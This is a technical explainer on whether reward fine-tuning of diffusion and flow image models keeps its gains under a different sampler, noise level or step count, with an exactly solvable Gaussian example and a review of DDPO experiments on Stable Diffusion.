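# Does reward fine-tuning of diffusion and flow models survive a change of sampler or step count?

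## Samplers, step counts and reward fine-tuning

Diffusion and flow models turn random noise into an image, a passage of text or a robot's movement by calling one neural network repeatedly. Between calls, a numerical procedure called the sampler uses the network's output to make the current state a little less noisy. Because the sampler is separate from the network, a user can swap it, run it for fewer steps or change how much randomness it injects without retraining. These choices change the output because the trained network does not by itself determine how generation proceeds, as Lim and Gandelsman (2026) point out in *Learning Sampling Parameters for Diffusion Models*.

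Reward fine-tuning trains a model further to raise the score its outputs receive, most often from a second network that imitates human preferences. Developers usually fine-tune with one sampler, one step count and one noise level, but the people who run the finished model often choose others. Whether the improvement survives depends on what the model learned before fine-tuning and how fine-tuning changes it.

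### Noise, score and velocity

To train a base model, developers take a clean example x₁, draw Gaussian noise ε of the same size, and mix the two:

xₜ = αₜ x₁ + βₜ ε

Time t runs from 0, where xₜ is pure noise, to 1, where xₜ is the clean example. Flow models commonly use the straight line αₜ = t, βₜ = 1 − t, while diffusion models follow other curves. The network takes xₜ and t and learns to predict the noise, the clean example or a combination of the two. Many clean examples could have produced the same xₜ, so the best prediction is an average over them.

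That average contains the score s(x, t), the gradient of the log density of the noised data at time t. The score points from x towards places where noised data is more common. It equals the negative of the average noise in x, divided by βₜ. In *Elucidating the Design Space of Diffusion-Based Generative Models*, Karras, Aittala and colleagues (2022) express the same fact using a denoiser, which gives the best guess of the clean image. The score is that guess minus the noisy image, all divided by the noise variance.

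A flow model learns a velocity v(x, t) instead, the average direction and speed at which xₜ moves as t increases. The score s and the velocity can each be computed from the other, so results about one kind of model carry over to the other kind. Domingo-Enrich, Drozdzal and colleagues (2024) give the general conversion in *Adjoint Matching*. On the straight line, it is v = x/t + ((1 − t)/t) s.

### One family of generating equations

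The simplest way to generate is to draw pure noise at t = 0 and follow the velocity, dx = v(x, t) dt. This is an ordinary differential equation (ODE). Once the starting noise is drawn, nothing else is random, and the same start always gives the same output. SDE sampling, named after stochastic differential equations, adds fresh noise throughout. Both belong to one family:

dx = [v(x, t) + ½ η² g(t)² s(x, t)] dt + η g(t) dB

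Here B is Brownian motion, the continuous version of adding small independent Gaussian noise. The rate g(t)² comes from the noising recipe and equals 2(1 − t)/t on the straight line. η is the stochasticity scale, as used in *Understanding Sampler Stochasticity in Training Diffusion Models for RLHF* (Sheng, Zhao and colleagues, 2025). Setting η = 0 leaves the ODE. Setting η = 1 gives the standard sampler of denoising diffusion probabilistic models (DDPM), up to a first-order approximation, and also the "memoryless" schedule that Adjoint Matching requires during fine-tuning. Papers on flow models often use another scale. For example, in *Alleviating Sparse Rewards by Modeling Step-Wise and Long-Term Sampling Effects* (2026), time runs the other way and the noise is a√(t/(1 − t)) for a chosen constant a, which corresponds to η = a/√2.

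The two terms that η switches on work against each other. The random kicks spread the samples out, and the extra score term pulls them back towards denser regions. For the right score the cancellation is exact, and the Fokker–Planck equation, which tracks how the density p of a cloud of samples changes over time, shows why. For this family it reads

∂p/∂t = −∇·(p v) − ½ η² g² ∇·(p s) + ½ η² g² ∇²p

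If s is the gradient of log p, then p s = ∇p, so ∇·(p s) = ∇²p, the last two terms cancel, and the equation no longer depends on η. Every member of the family starts from the same noise distribution and obeys this same equation, so they all produce the same distribution of outputs. Song, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2020) derived the noiseless case in *Score-Based Generative Modeling through Stochastic Differential Equations*, and Winther, Jeha and colleagues (2026) give the argument for any amount of noise in *Introduction to Stochastic Differential Equations for Generative Machine Learning*. The distributions are equal at each moment, but individual paths can differ, as *A Unified Measure-Theoretic View of Diffusion, Score-Based, and Flow Matching Generative Models* (2026) stresses. The same starting noise can produce quite different images at η = 0 and η = 1.

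Now put a trained network's estimate ŝ in place of s, and compute the velocity from ŝ as well. The cancellation leaves a remainder:

½ η² g² ∇·(p (∇log p − ŝ))

Here p is the density of the samples that the process generates with this network. The remainder vanishes if ŝ is the score of p at every time. An error in ŝ that only circulates probability, without changing the density anywhere, would also be harmless. A perfectly trained base model meets the score condition because its samples at time t have the same distribution as its noised training data. An arbitrary change to the network breaks this condition, even if the change improves the outputs under one value of η.

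### From equations to steps

A computer cannot follow these equations continuously, so samplers take finite steps. An Euler step evaluates the network once and moves in a straight line for a time Δt. When η is above zero, the sampler also adds Gaussian noise of variance η²g²Δt at each step, and the method is called Euler–Maruyama. Either way, the step count equals the number of function evaluations (NFE).

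*Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models* (Song, Meng and Ermon, 2020) introduced a sampler, DDIM, with a slightly different update. The sampler uses the network's noise estimate to predict a clean image, then noises that prediction to the next, lower level. Part of the added noise is the network's own estimate, and part can be fresh. With no fresh noise the sampler is deterministic, which is what people usually mean by "DDIM". If it adds as much fresh noise as DDPM, it reproduces DDPM. The same network works with any of these amounts of fresh noise because its training loss depends only on the noised images at each level, not on the path between levels. For the same reason, the sampler can skip levels. A network trained on 1,000 levels can generate images using a small fraction of them, and Song, Meng and Ermon reported good images 10 to 50 times faster than with DDPM.

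Higher-order solvers use extra network evaluations to make each step more accurate. Heun's method takes an Euler step, evaluates the network again at the point it reaches, and then redoes the step using the average of the two directions. Karras and colleagues omit this correction on the last step, so N steps require 2N − 1 evaluations. The 35 evaluations per image they report on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs, therefore correspond to 18 steps.

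"A different sampler" can mean a different noise level, a different step count, or a different solver or time grid. The time grid sets where the steps fall along the noise levels, and it matters even when the number of steps is fixed. Karras and colleagues found that a grid that nearly equalizes the error of each step produces worse images than one that concentrates the steps towards the clean end.

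Only the noise level η changes the equation. Step count, solver and grid change how accurately the sampler solves it, so their effects fade with enough steps, while a difference due to η remains unless the network is the true score. Increasing the step count can therefore help tell the causes apart, as an older result shows. Song, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues ran the same CIFAR-10 weights with and without sampling noise and measured the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares generated with real images and is better when lower. For a variance-preserving model, which shrinks the image as it adds noise, FID was 3.21 with noise and 3.59 without at 1,000 steps, and 3.19 and 3.23 at 2,000. Most of the apparent effect of randomness at 1,000 steps was therefore discretization error, the error of taking finite steps. For a variance-exploding model, which adds noise without shrinking the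 image, FID was 4.79 with noise and 15.41 without at 1,000 steps, and 4.74 and 10.54 at 2,000. The noiseless sampler improved with more steps, but these runs don't show where it would have stopped improving.

Fine-tuning work often changes several of these settings at once, for example by training on a few noisy steps and generating with many noiseless ones. *PRECISE* (2026), a sampler for reinforcement learning on flow models, separates the choice of how much noise to add for exploration from the choice of how accurately to discretize the resulting equation at small step counts. *Finite Difference Flow Optimization for RL Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models* (2026) does not use Euler–Maruyama. Its sampler takes an ODE step to a noise level below the target, then adds enough fresh noise to return to the target. Two training runs that both use stochastic sampling can therefore use different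 solvers.

### What reward fine-tuning optimizes

Let r(x) be the reward of a finished output and p the distribution that the fine-tuned model generates. The usual objective is to maximize

E[r(x)] − β KL(p ‖ p_base)

The second term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far p has moved from the base model's distribution, and β sets how heavily that movement is penalized. The penalty is useful because reward models are neural networks that misjudge some inputs. Domingo-Enrich, Drozdzal and colleagues note that a generator trained only to maximize the reward can produce samples that score well but look wrong. Some methods still omit the penalty. Sheng and colleagues, for example, give the objective of denoising diffusion policy optimization (DDPO), an early reinforcement-learning method for diffusion models, as the expected reward alone.

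With the penalty, the best possible p has a closed form, the tilted distribution:

p_tilt(x) ∝ p_base(x) exp(r(x)/β)

The objective equals a constant minus β KL(p ‖ p_tilt), so it is largest when p = p_tilt. If two images are equally likely under the base model and their rewards differ by 1, then at β = 0.5 the higher-reward image becomes e² ≈ 7.4 times as likely as the other. *A unified perspective on fine-tuning and sampling with diffusion and flow models* (Domingo-Enrich, Du and Albergo, 2026) uses the same target with β absorbed into the reward.

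The target specifies only the distribution of finished outputs, so under a given sampler, many networks that behave differently at intermediate noise levels can reach it. One of them is the true score of the tilted distribution at every noise level. With that network, the choice of η would again make no difference, but the objective does not favor it over the others. Sheng and colleagues show that, in general, the optimal network is approximately the base score plus ∇r/β at the end of generation, while at intermediate times there is no fixed relation between the network, the reward and the density of the samples. Noisy and noiseless sampling can therefore give different distributions after fine-tuning, even if they gave the same one before.

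If the problem comes from training with one sampler, an obvious remedy is to train with many. One obstacle is the compute this requires. Every training image takes a complete run of the sampler, and network evaluations use nearly all of the compute, so developers keep the step count during training as low as they can. Including higher step counts would multiply the compute needed.

The other obstacle is that reinforcement learning needs randomness to explore. Methods such as DDPO treat each denoising step as an action and make the actions that led to high rewards more probable. They rely on noisy steps, where the next state has a Gaussian density, given the current one, that they can compute and differentiate. ODE steps are deterministic, so they have no such density to adjust. Because flow models normally run as ODEs, developers who apply these methods to them add noise during training.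 Users then tend to sample without the noise, because noiseless sampling is repeatable and needs fewer steps.

Some methods can train without adding noise during sampling. *Simple Endpoint Reward Finetuning* (2026) turns reward improvement into a regression problem and works with as few as five ODE steps per training image on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, a text-to-image model. Such a method removes the mismatch in noise level for users who also sample without noise, but the mismatch in step count remains because few people generate their final images in five steps.

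### Reward models and two measures

Four reward models recur in the experiments, and their scales are very different. Sheng and colleagues measured the scores in the table on Stable Diffusion 1.5, an older open text-to-image model, before any fine-tuning. The last column is the mean score under a noisy sampler with η = 1.2 minus the mean score under the ODE sampler.

| Reward model | What it estimates | Base score | Noisy minus noiseless |
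|---|---|---|---|
| ImageReward | how annotators would rank an image for its prompt | 0.32 | 0.160 |
| PickScore | which image users would pick for a prompt | 20.69 | 0.115 |
| HPSv2 (Human Preference Score; newer work often uses v2.1) | which image people would prefer for a prompt | 0.253 | 0.0047 |
| Aesthetic score | how attractive people would find the image, whatever the prompt | 5.38 | 0.162 |

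All four differences are positive on a model that had not yet been fine-tuned on any reward. The theory predicts zero, but its conditions do not hold in practice because the steps are finite and the learned score is imperfect. Text-to-image systems also commonly use classifier-free guidance, which amplifies the difference between the network's output with the prompt and its output without it. The resulting field is generally not the score of the distribution it generates, so the theory would not guarantee a difference of zero even if the network were perfect.

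This makes it harder to measure what survives. The obvious measure is the reward gap, the difference in mean reward between two samplers run on the same fine-tuned weights. Sheng and colleagues define it for SDE and ODE sampling. The gap shows how much reward a user loses through the choice of sampler, but it mixes the effect of fine-tuning with any difference between the samplers that existed before fine-tuning.

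The retained gain separates the two by comparing each sampler with the base model under that same sampler:

retained gain = (fine-tuned − base, new sampler) / (fine-tuned − base, training sampler)

A value of 1 means the whole improvement carried over, 0 means none did, and a negative value means fine-tuning made the outputs worse under the new sampler. Values can also exceed 1.

The reward gap and the retained gain can lead to opposite conclusions. In Sheng and colleagues' experiments, the untuned model had a mean ImageReward of 0.54 when sampled with noise and 0.38 without, on a set of prompts about animals. If training with noise raised both figures by 0.50, the reward gap would still be 0.16, which looks like a loss, but the retained gain would be exactly 1. If a developer instead trained without noise and the tuned model reached 0.80 under both samplers, the reward gap would be zero,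 but the gain would be 0.42 without noise and 0.26 with it, a retained gain of 0.62.

Sheng and colleagues also define an improvement over the base model, but they do not specify a separate sampler for the base. Their theory does not require one, since every η gives an ideal base model the same outputs. With real weights the choice matters, and a difference of 0.16 is large compared with a gain of a few tenths. The retained gain is a ratio, so it is unreliable when fine-tuning has barely changed the reward under the training sampler. The denominator is then close to zero, and ordinary sampling error can give the ratio almost any value. The retained gain is therefore informative only where the original gain was clear.

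## A one-dimensional model that can be solved exactly

In a real image model, an imperfect network, finite steps and a nonlinear reward all affect what happens when the sampler changes. With one-dimensional Gaussian data and a linear reward, these causes can be studied one at a time. The calculation below starts with a perfect network and infinitely small steps, so that only the noise level matters, and then adds finite steps.

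### The base model and the reward

Suppose the data are single numbers with the distribution N(0,1), the normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The forward process

dX = −X dt + √2 dB

runs for a time T. It shrinks each number towards zero and adds just enough randomness to keep the variance at 1. The noised data therefore have the distribution N(0,1) at every noise level, and the base score is always −x.

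Generation runs the other way. Let s be the remaining noise time, which falls from T at the start of generation to 0 at the end, and let τ = T − s be the time already spent. The rate g² equals 2 here, so a sampler with stochasticity scale η follows

dy = [y + (1 + η²) · score] dτ + η√2 dB

With the base score −y, this becomes dy = −η² y dτ + η√2 dB. For any η above zero, the sampler pulls y towards zero and adds noise that restores the variance, so the output is N(0,1). At η = 0, the sampler is an ODE and returns its starting noise unchanged, which is correct because that noise is already N(0,1).

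Let the reward be r(x) = a·x with a > 0, and set the penalty weight β to 1 (any other β replaces a with a/β). The tilted density is proportional to exp(−x²/2 + a·x), so it is N(a,1). Ideal fine-tuning therefore moves the mean output from 0 to a and leaves the variance unchanged. The mean reward is a times the mean output, and it is zero for the base model under every η. The retained gain is therefore the fine-tuned model's mean output under the new sampler divided by its mean output under the training sampler.

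### The optimal network for one noise level

The penalty in this calculation applies to the whole generation path, including the intermediate states. Unlike a penalty on finished outputs alone, it singles out one best network. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues treat fine-tuning in this way, as a control problem, and use a classical result for its solution. The best extra drift is the sampler's noise variance per unit time, 2η², multiplied by the gradient of

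log E[exp(r(output)) | current state y]

where the average runs over the base sampler's possible continuations from y.

Here that average has a closed form. With noise time s remaining, the base sampler's output is normal with mean y·e^(−η²s) and variance 1 − e^(−2η²s). For a normal variable x with mean m and variance V, the logarithm of the average of exp(a·x) is a·m + a²V/2. Only the first term depends on y, so its gradient in y is a·e^(−η²s) and the best extra drift is 2η²a·e^(−η²s).

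The network supplies a score, which the sampler multiplies by 1 + η². To produce the best drift, fine-tuning must therefore shift the score by

δ(s) = 2η²a·e^(−η²s) / (1 + η²)

The forward process turns the tilted distribution N(a,1) into N(a·e^(−s), 1), whose score is −x + a·e^(−s), so the true score shifts by a·e^(−s). The network's shift matches this at every noise level if η = 1. Otherwise the two shifts differ in size and in how quickly they fade with s. At the end of generation, where the true shift is a, the network's shift is 0.4a if it was trained at η = 0.5 and 1.38a if it was trained at η = 1.5. Sheng and colleagues approximate the fine-tuned network as the base score plus the reward gradient, which in this model is correct only at η = 1.

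The trained network also differs from the score of its own samples. During a training run, samples with noise time s remaining have mean a·e^(−η²s), so their score is shifted by the same amount. The network's shift is 2η²/(1 + η²) times that. This mismatch stops the terms in the Fokker–Planck equation from cancelling when the noise level changes.

### Changing the noise level

Now run the trained network in a sampler with a different scale, η′. The mean m of the samples follows

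dm/dτ = −η′² m + (1 + η′²) δ(s)

A push made with time s remaining shrinks by a factor e^(−η′²s) before generation ends. Adding up all the pushes gives the mean output:

m = (1 + η′²) ∫₀ᵀ e^(−η′²s) δ(s) ds

For large T this is

m = 2aη²(1 + η′²) / ((1 + η²)(η² + η′²))

The variance stays at 1 because the push is the same for every y, so the output is N(m,1). Rearranging the formula shows when m is correct:

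m/a = 1 + (1 − η²)(η² − η′²) / ((1 + η²)(η² + η′²))

The second term is zero if the user keeps the training sampler (η′ = η). It is also zero if η = 1, whatever η′ the user chooses. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues prove a general version of this second result.

| Training scale η | Mean output, ODE sampling (η′ = 0) | Mean output, standard noise (η′ = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.60a | 0.64a |
| 1 | a | a |
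| 1.2 | 0.82a | 0.97a |
| 1.5 | 0.62a | 0.85a |

Two opposing effects produce the ODE column. Without noise, the sampler multiplies the score by 1 instead of 1 + η², which weakens each push. But the pull towards zero also disappears, so early pushes no longer fade, which exactly doubles their combined effect. The result is 2a/(1 + η²), which equals a only when η = 1. It approaches 2a as the training noise shrinks to zero, and 0 as the training noise grows.

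A retained gain of 1.60 raises the mean reward but lowers the penalized objective. The KL divergence between N(m,1) and N(0,1) is m²/2, so the objective is a·m − m²/2, which equals 0.50a² at the target m = a. At m = 1.60a, the mean reward is 60% higher, but the objective is only 0.32a². This is lower than the 0.43a² obtained when the mean falls short of the target at m = 0.62a.

These results hold only when T is large compared with 1/η², because the base sampler's output has correlation e^(−η²T) with its starting noise, which the control cannot change. With T = 5 and η = 0.5, the fine-tuned model reaches only 0.92a under its training sampler and 1.14a under ODE sampling. For longer T, the output is nearly independent of the starting noise for every positive η, and every row of the table reaches a under its own training sampler. Independence from the starting noise is therefore not enough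 to keep the gain the same when the sampler changes.

In Sheng and colleagues' Gaussian examples, the gap vanishes for long T at every η because they fix the control's time profile in advance to match that of the true tilted score and optimize only the control's size.

The ratios don't depend on the variance of the data. If the data are N(0,λ), the target mean is λa, and the same integral gives λa times the same factor. Gaussian data in many dimensions split into independent one-dimensional Gaussians, so the table holds for any Gaussian data with a linear reward, provided the steps are very small and T is large.

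### Changing the step count

We now fix η = 1, so that the trained network is the exact tilted score, and generate samples without noise over T = 5. The trained model's ODE drift, y plus the score, equals a·e^(−s). The base model's drift is zero, so its ODE is solved exactly at any step count.

Take N equal Euler steps of size h = T/N. Each step uses the drift at its starting point, where the remaining time is a multiple of h. The mean output is therefore

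m = a·h (e^(−h) + e^(−2h) + … + e^(−Nh)) = a·h(1 − e^(−T)) / (e^h − 1)

The push grows throughout generation, but each Euler step uses the smaller value from the start of the step, so the output always falls short. Even with infinitely many steps, the mean would be 0.993a rather than a, because generation starts from N(0,1) instead of the slightly shifted noise distribution that matches the tilted data.

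The table also includes a noisy sampler with η′ = 1 and Euler–Maruyama steps. Its mean is very close to 2ah/(e^h − 1 + h), and its variance is close to 1/(1 − h/2).

| Steps | Mean, ODE | Mean, noisy | Variance, noisy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.58a | 0.74a | 2.00 |
| 10 | 0.77a | 0.87a | 1.33 |
| 20 | 0.87a | 0.94a | 1.14 |
| 50 | 0.94a | 0.97a | 1.05 |
| 100 | 0.97a | 0.99a | 1.03 |

The noisy sampler gets closer to the right mean but spreads its outputs too widely. The base model has the same excess variance, but the ODE error appears only after fine-tuning.

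So far the network has been the exact tilted score. Training with few steps instead produces a network that compensates for the small step count. Suppose a developer uses 10 ODE steps and scales up the shift, keeping its time profile, until the mean output is exactly a. The required factor is 1/0.766, or about 1.31. If a user then samples from this network with a different number of steps, the mean is 0.76a with 5 steps, about 1.23a with 50 steps (1.31 × 0.944a), and 1.30a with unlimited steps.

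Switching to a more accurate solver has the same effect as adding steps. Five full Heun steps use ten network evaluations, the same number as ten Euler steps. Heun gives 1.07a on the exact tilted score and 1.40a on the compensated network, so at equal compute the more accurate solver moves the compensated network's output further from the target.

Coarse steps can also reduce how much of the gain is retained when switching from noisy to noiseless sampling at η = 1. Reinforcement learning commonly optimizes the finite steps themselves. For 10 noisy Euler–Maruyama steps, the best control shifts the score by a(1 − h)^(k−1) when there are k steps left to take. Under the training sampler this gives a mean of 1.33a, because the 10-step base distribution is N(0, 1.33) and tilting it by exp(a·x) moves its mean to 1.33a. Ten ODE steps at the same noise levels give a mean of a, so the retained gain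 is 0.75, whereas the continuous-time theory predicts 1. With 50 steps in both training and generation, the retained gain is 0.95.

If the user adds steps after such training, the sampler also calls the network at noise levels between the ten used in training. The training objective does not constrain the network there, so the result depends on how the network interpolates.

### How solver error depends on the drift

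A solver has order p if its error is at most proportional to h^p for a small enough step size h. *An Algorithmic Introduction to Numerical Simulation of Stochastic Differential Equations* (Higham, 2001) distinguishes two kinds of error for equations with noise. Strong error is the average distance between the numerical and exact results when both use the same random noise. Weak error is the error in an average over many runs. Euler's method for ODEs has order 1. Under suitable conditions, Euler–Maruyama has weak order 1 but only strong order 1/2, and Higham's simulations of a simple equation gave fitted orders of 0.99 (weak) and 0.54 (strong).

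Mean reward is an average, so weak order is what matters for it, and halving the step should roughly halve the error. In the ODE column above, the shortfall from 0.993a follows this rule, falling from 0.23a at 10 steps to 0.12a at 20. Strong order matters to someone who wants the same random seed to produce the same image at a different step count. It rises to 1 if the noise coefficient is constant, as it is in this model (Higham 2010, *Euler–Maruyama*, lecture slides).

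These orders also depend on how smooth the drift is. *A note on the weak rate of convergence for the Euler-Maruyama scheme* (Holland, 2022) studies bounded drifts that are only α-Hölder, meaning the drift changes by at most a constant times d^α between points a distance d apart, with α between 0 and 1. The weak order is then almost (1 + α)/2, or about 0.75 for α = 0.5. *Convergence in total variation of the Euler-Maruyama scheme applied to diffusion processes* (Bencheikh and Jourdain, 2020) assumes constant noise and a drift that is bounded but need not be smooth, and proves order 1/2 for the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event. With some extra regularity, the order returns to about 1.

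Even for a smooth drift, the error depends on how much the drift changes along the path. An Euler step of size h on an ODE has an error of about ½h² times the drift's rate of change. In the base model the drift is always zero, so the error is zero. In the fine-tuned model the drift rises from almost 0 to a, and the errors add up to about ½ha. At 10 steps this estimate is 0.25a, close to the actual 0.23a. Fine-tuning raises the solver error here because it adds a drift that varies during generation, and a stronger reward increases the error in proportion.

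Fine-tuning can also lower solver error. For example, if the data were N(a,1) and the reward were −a·x, the tilted distribution would be N(0,1), and fine-tuning would remove the varying push.

A nonlinear reward can also make the score steeper. With the original data, the reward r(x) = −1.5x², which favors values near zero, gives the tilted distribution N(0,¼). The slope of its score at the end of generation is −4, compared with −1 before fine-tuning. With the exact tilted score, ten ODE steps produce a standard deviation of 0.74 instead of 0.5. Ten steps achieve 60% of the continuous ODE's reward gain and 50 steps achieve 92%, compared with 77% and 95% for the linear reward.

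General bounds for score-based sampling contain the same dependence on steepness. In *Geometry and Stochastic Analysis of Flow and Diffusion Models*, a survey, Mirafzali and Marinescu (2026) give one for a noisy sampler and the same forward process as in this example. Up to a constant, the total variation distance between the output and the data is at most

e^(−T) √KL(data ‖ N(0,I)) + (L√(dh) + L·m₂·h)√T + ε√T

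The first term is the error from starting at pure noise, the second is the discretization error, and the third is the error from an imperfect network. L limits how fast the score can change with x, d is the number of dimensions, m₂ is the root-mean-square size of the data and ε is the score error. The number of steps that guarantees a given accuracy grows roughly as L²d. After fine-tuning, the tilted distribution replaces the data. The linear reward leaves L at 1 and raises only m₂. The quadratic reward raises L from 1 to 4, so the number of steps that guarantees the same accuracy grows about sixteenfold. This is an upper limit, and the number of steps actually needed may grow much less.

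Later work has weakened these assumptions. Mirafzali and Marinescu describe results that do not require a smooth score and in which the number of steps needed grows linearly with dimension. *Entropy-Based Dimension-Free Convergence and Loss-Adaptive Schedules for Diffusion Models* (2026) removes dimension from the bound on discretization error, which becomes a multiple of H²/K, where H is the entropy of the data and K is the number of steps. It also notes that practical models produce good samples in tens to hundreds of steps, far fewer than bounds that grow with dimension would suggest.

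All of these bounds require the network to be close to the score of the tilted target distribution. A network trained at η = 0.5 does not meet this requirement, even if training has found the exact optimum. The difference between the network and the target score counts as score error, and using more steps does not remove it.

### Network error, real data and real rewards

The example so far has assumed that every network is exact. If the score instead has a small constant error e, ODE sampling over T = 5 accumulates the error and shifts the mean output by 5e. With η′ = 1, the sampler multiplies the score by 2 but also keeps pulling the result back towards zero, so the shift is only about 2e. Removing the noise can therefore make an imperfect network's output worse even if the fine-tuning itself would transfer perfectly.

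Mirafzali and Marinescu describe the same trade-off for diffusion models in general. ODE samplers can take larger steps but carry score errors forward undamped. Guarantees for noisy samplers require only a small average score error. For ODE samplers, that is not enough to guarantee a small total variation distance, so the theory adds conditions such as a limit on the error in the score's derivatives. *Error accumulation in reverse diffusion with an imperfect score* (2026) observes that theorists have mostly accepted the ε√T term as unavoidable and worked on discretization instead, and asks whether weaker measures of error would reduce this growth with T.

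In *Diffusion models for Gaussian distributions*, Pierret and Galerne (2024) measured both kinds of error on high-dimensional Gaussian data. They first gave the data the same covariance as the CIFAR-10 photographs, used the exact score, and stopped generation slightly before the end, as is usual. They measured the Wasserstein distance, which reflects how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. Going from 50 to 1,000 steps reduced this distance from 4.68 to 0.27 for Euler–Maruyama, from 1.79 to 0.25 for Euler on the ODE, and from 0.59 to 0.19 for Heun.

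Pierret and Galerne then trained a standard network on a Gaussian model of an image texture and generated with 1,000 steps. With the exact score, Heun was more accurate than Euler–Maruyama, with an error of 3.73 compared with 5.16. With the trained network, Heun was less accurate, with an error of 56.7 compared with 15.6. The network was by far the largest source of error, and they suggest that adding fresh noise at each step helps keep its errors from accumulating. The experiment involved no reward, so network error alone could make an image model lose quality when it is switched to ODE sampling.

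The exact calculation does not extend easily to real image data, which are not Gaussian. Pierret and Galerne know of no exact solution to the generating equations even for a mixture of Gaussians, whose score has a formula. In many dimensions, each direction has its own scale, so a step size that is adequate for some directions can be too coarse for others. A nonlinear reward can make the best push depend on the current sample, which changes the shape of the output distribution as well as its mean.

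Real training also may not reach the optimum. The calculation lets the score shift take any value at each noise level, but a real network uses the same weights at all of them, and developers often stop training early. Without the KL penalty, the linear reward in this example would have no optimum, because a larger shift would always increase the reward.

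## Policy-gradient training of Stable Diffusion at 50 steps

DDPO fine-tunes a diffusion model through one fixed sampler and, in its original form, has no KL penalty, so its gains could depend heavily on the step count used in training. In a small experiment on Stable Diffusion, they did, and the researchers who ran it proposed a method that leaves the step count out of the training objective.

### Denoising steps as actions

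*Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (Black, Janner and colleagues, 2023) describes generation as a sequence of decisions. The state is the prompt, the time and the current noisy image x. The action is the next, slightly cleaner image x′, drawn from a Gaussian whose mean comes from the network and whose variance comes from the sampler. The reward is zero until the last step, when the reward model scores the finished image.

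DDPO generates a batch of images, stores every intermediate state, and moves the network's weights θ in the direction

E[r(finished image) · Σ ∇_θ log p_θ(x′ | x, prompt)]

The policy gradient is a sum over all the steps of one image. Each term raises the probability of one action, scaled by the image's final reward. Black and colleagues normalize rewards separately for each prompt, so when an image scores above its prompt's average, the update makes all 50 of its steps more likely. We can't tell from a single image which steps affected the reward. Over many images, the contributions from irrelevant steps average out because their noise is unrelated to the reward.

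This version uses each batch for one update. A second version makes several updates per batch, weighting each term by the ratio of the action's new probability to its old one. It limits these updates by clipping the ratio, as in proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning method. Black and colleagues needed a very narrow clip range of 0.0001, so a denoising step stops contributing once its probability has moved about 0.01% in the rewarded direction.

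The time grid enters through the density of each step. For an Euler–Maruyama step of size Δt, the next state is x′ = x + b_θ(x, t)Δt + ηg√Δt z, where b_θ is the sampler's whole drift and z is standard Gaussian noise. The log density is

log p_θ(x′ | x) = −|x′ − x − b_θ(x, t)Δt|² / (2η²g²Δt) + constant

and its gradient is

∇_θ log p_θ(x′ | x) = (√Δt / (ηg)) z · ∇_θ b_θ(x, t)

The grid therefore sets the weight √Δt of each term and the noise levels at which training evaluates the network. It also affects the finished image, and so the reward. Doubling the number of steps halves the variance of each term but doubles the number of terms, so the overall size of the gradient hardly changes. The training objective does change, because with 50 steps the formula gives the exact gradient of the mean reward of 50-step images, including any error from using only 50 steps. Training can raise this reward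 by improving the model or by compensating for the coarse steps, and the objective does not distinguish between the two.

The effect of clipping also depends on the step size Δt, because a small change in b_θ moves the probability ratio by an amount proportional to √Δt. A clip range chosen at 50 steps therefore allows changes in b_θ about twice as large at 200 steps.

Training also fits the model to a particular guidance weight, which is another sampler setting. Black and colleagues fixed the weight at 5.0 and used the guided prediction in both training and generation. When they left guidance out of training in a simpler reward-weighted method, performance deteriorated quickly after the first round. They suspect that each update left the guidance weight miscalibrated.

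Black and colleagues tested whether gains carried over to new prompts. A model trained for aesthetic quality on 45 animals also improved on 38 other animals and, to a lesser degree, on 50 everyday objects. But their formulation assumes a fixed sampler.

### The test at 25, 50 and 100 steps

In *Score as Action*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Stable Diffusion v1.4 with DDPO on one fixed prompt for 60 training steps, using 50 denoising steps per image. They then generated images from the checkpoints with 25, 50 and 100 denoising steps. The average ImageReward rose by 0.046 at 50 steps and by less than 0.016 at 100, so less than about 35% of the gain remained at 100 steps. The rise at 25 steps was also much smaller than at 50.

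This is weak evidence because the original gain was less than a third of the ImageReward difference between noisy and noiseless sampling on untuned Stable Diffusion 1.5. Sampling error could also be large. If the scores of individual images for this prompt had a standard deviation of 0.5, then with 100 images from before training and 100 from after, the measured gain would have a standard error of 0.07, which is more than the gain itself. Reducing that error to 0.01 would take about 5,000 images in each set, or fewer if both sets used the same starting noise.

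Zhao and colleagues give no standard errors for the two increases. Black and colleagues used DDPO to raise the average aesthetic score for the prompt "wolf" from 5.95 to 6.63, with a standard error of 0.03 on each average. Testing whether a gain that clear survives a change in step count would be much more informative. The test would need many prompts and several training runs to show how often the loss occurs.

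Even if the figures are accurate, the cause is uncertain. In the exactly solvable model, a network that compensates for coarse steps overshoots when the user adds steps, which would raise a linear reward at 100 steps. ImageReward is not linear, so overshooting could lower its score. Training may also have made the network worse at the noise levels that the 50-step grid skips.

### Related experiments

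Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2024) come closest to a replication in *Aligning Few-Step Diffusion Models with Dense Reward Difference Learning*, where they fine-tuned SD-Turbo, a model distilled to generate images in very few steps. They found that reinforcement learning on runs of 8 to 50 steps overfits to those runs and harms generation in 1 to 4 steps. In their sample images, DDPO's few-step outputs were blurrier than the untuned model's, which suggests that the gain at few steps was negative.

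Zhang and colleagues attribute this to DDPO's reward, which depends only on the final image. A short run ends with an estimate of the clean image that a longer run would refine further, and DDPO never scores that estimate. Their method scores the predicted clean image at selected steps and interpolates the rewards for the rest. They prefer this to mixing runs of different lengths, which made training unstable.

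In a larger experiment, *FewStepRL* (Lin, Ren and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned a distilled version of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium at four steps with seven methods, then generated images at 4, 8, 16 and 32 steps. Changing the step count had a milder effect here, and the training rewards stayed nearly flat. From 4 to 32 steps, HPSv3, a preference score not used in training, changed by between +1.0% and −6.8% for six of the seven methods.

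Without reward fine-tuning, the distilled model's HPSv3 fell by 17%, so those small losses don't show that the gain from tuning shrank. At four steps, the untuned model scored 10.3 and a tuned model scored 13.2, a gain of 2.9. If the tuned score fell by 6.8% at 32 steps and the untuned score by 17%, the gain would grow to about 3.8, a retained gain of 1.3 (3.8 divided by 2.9).

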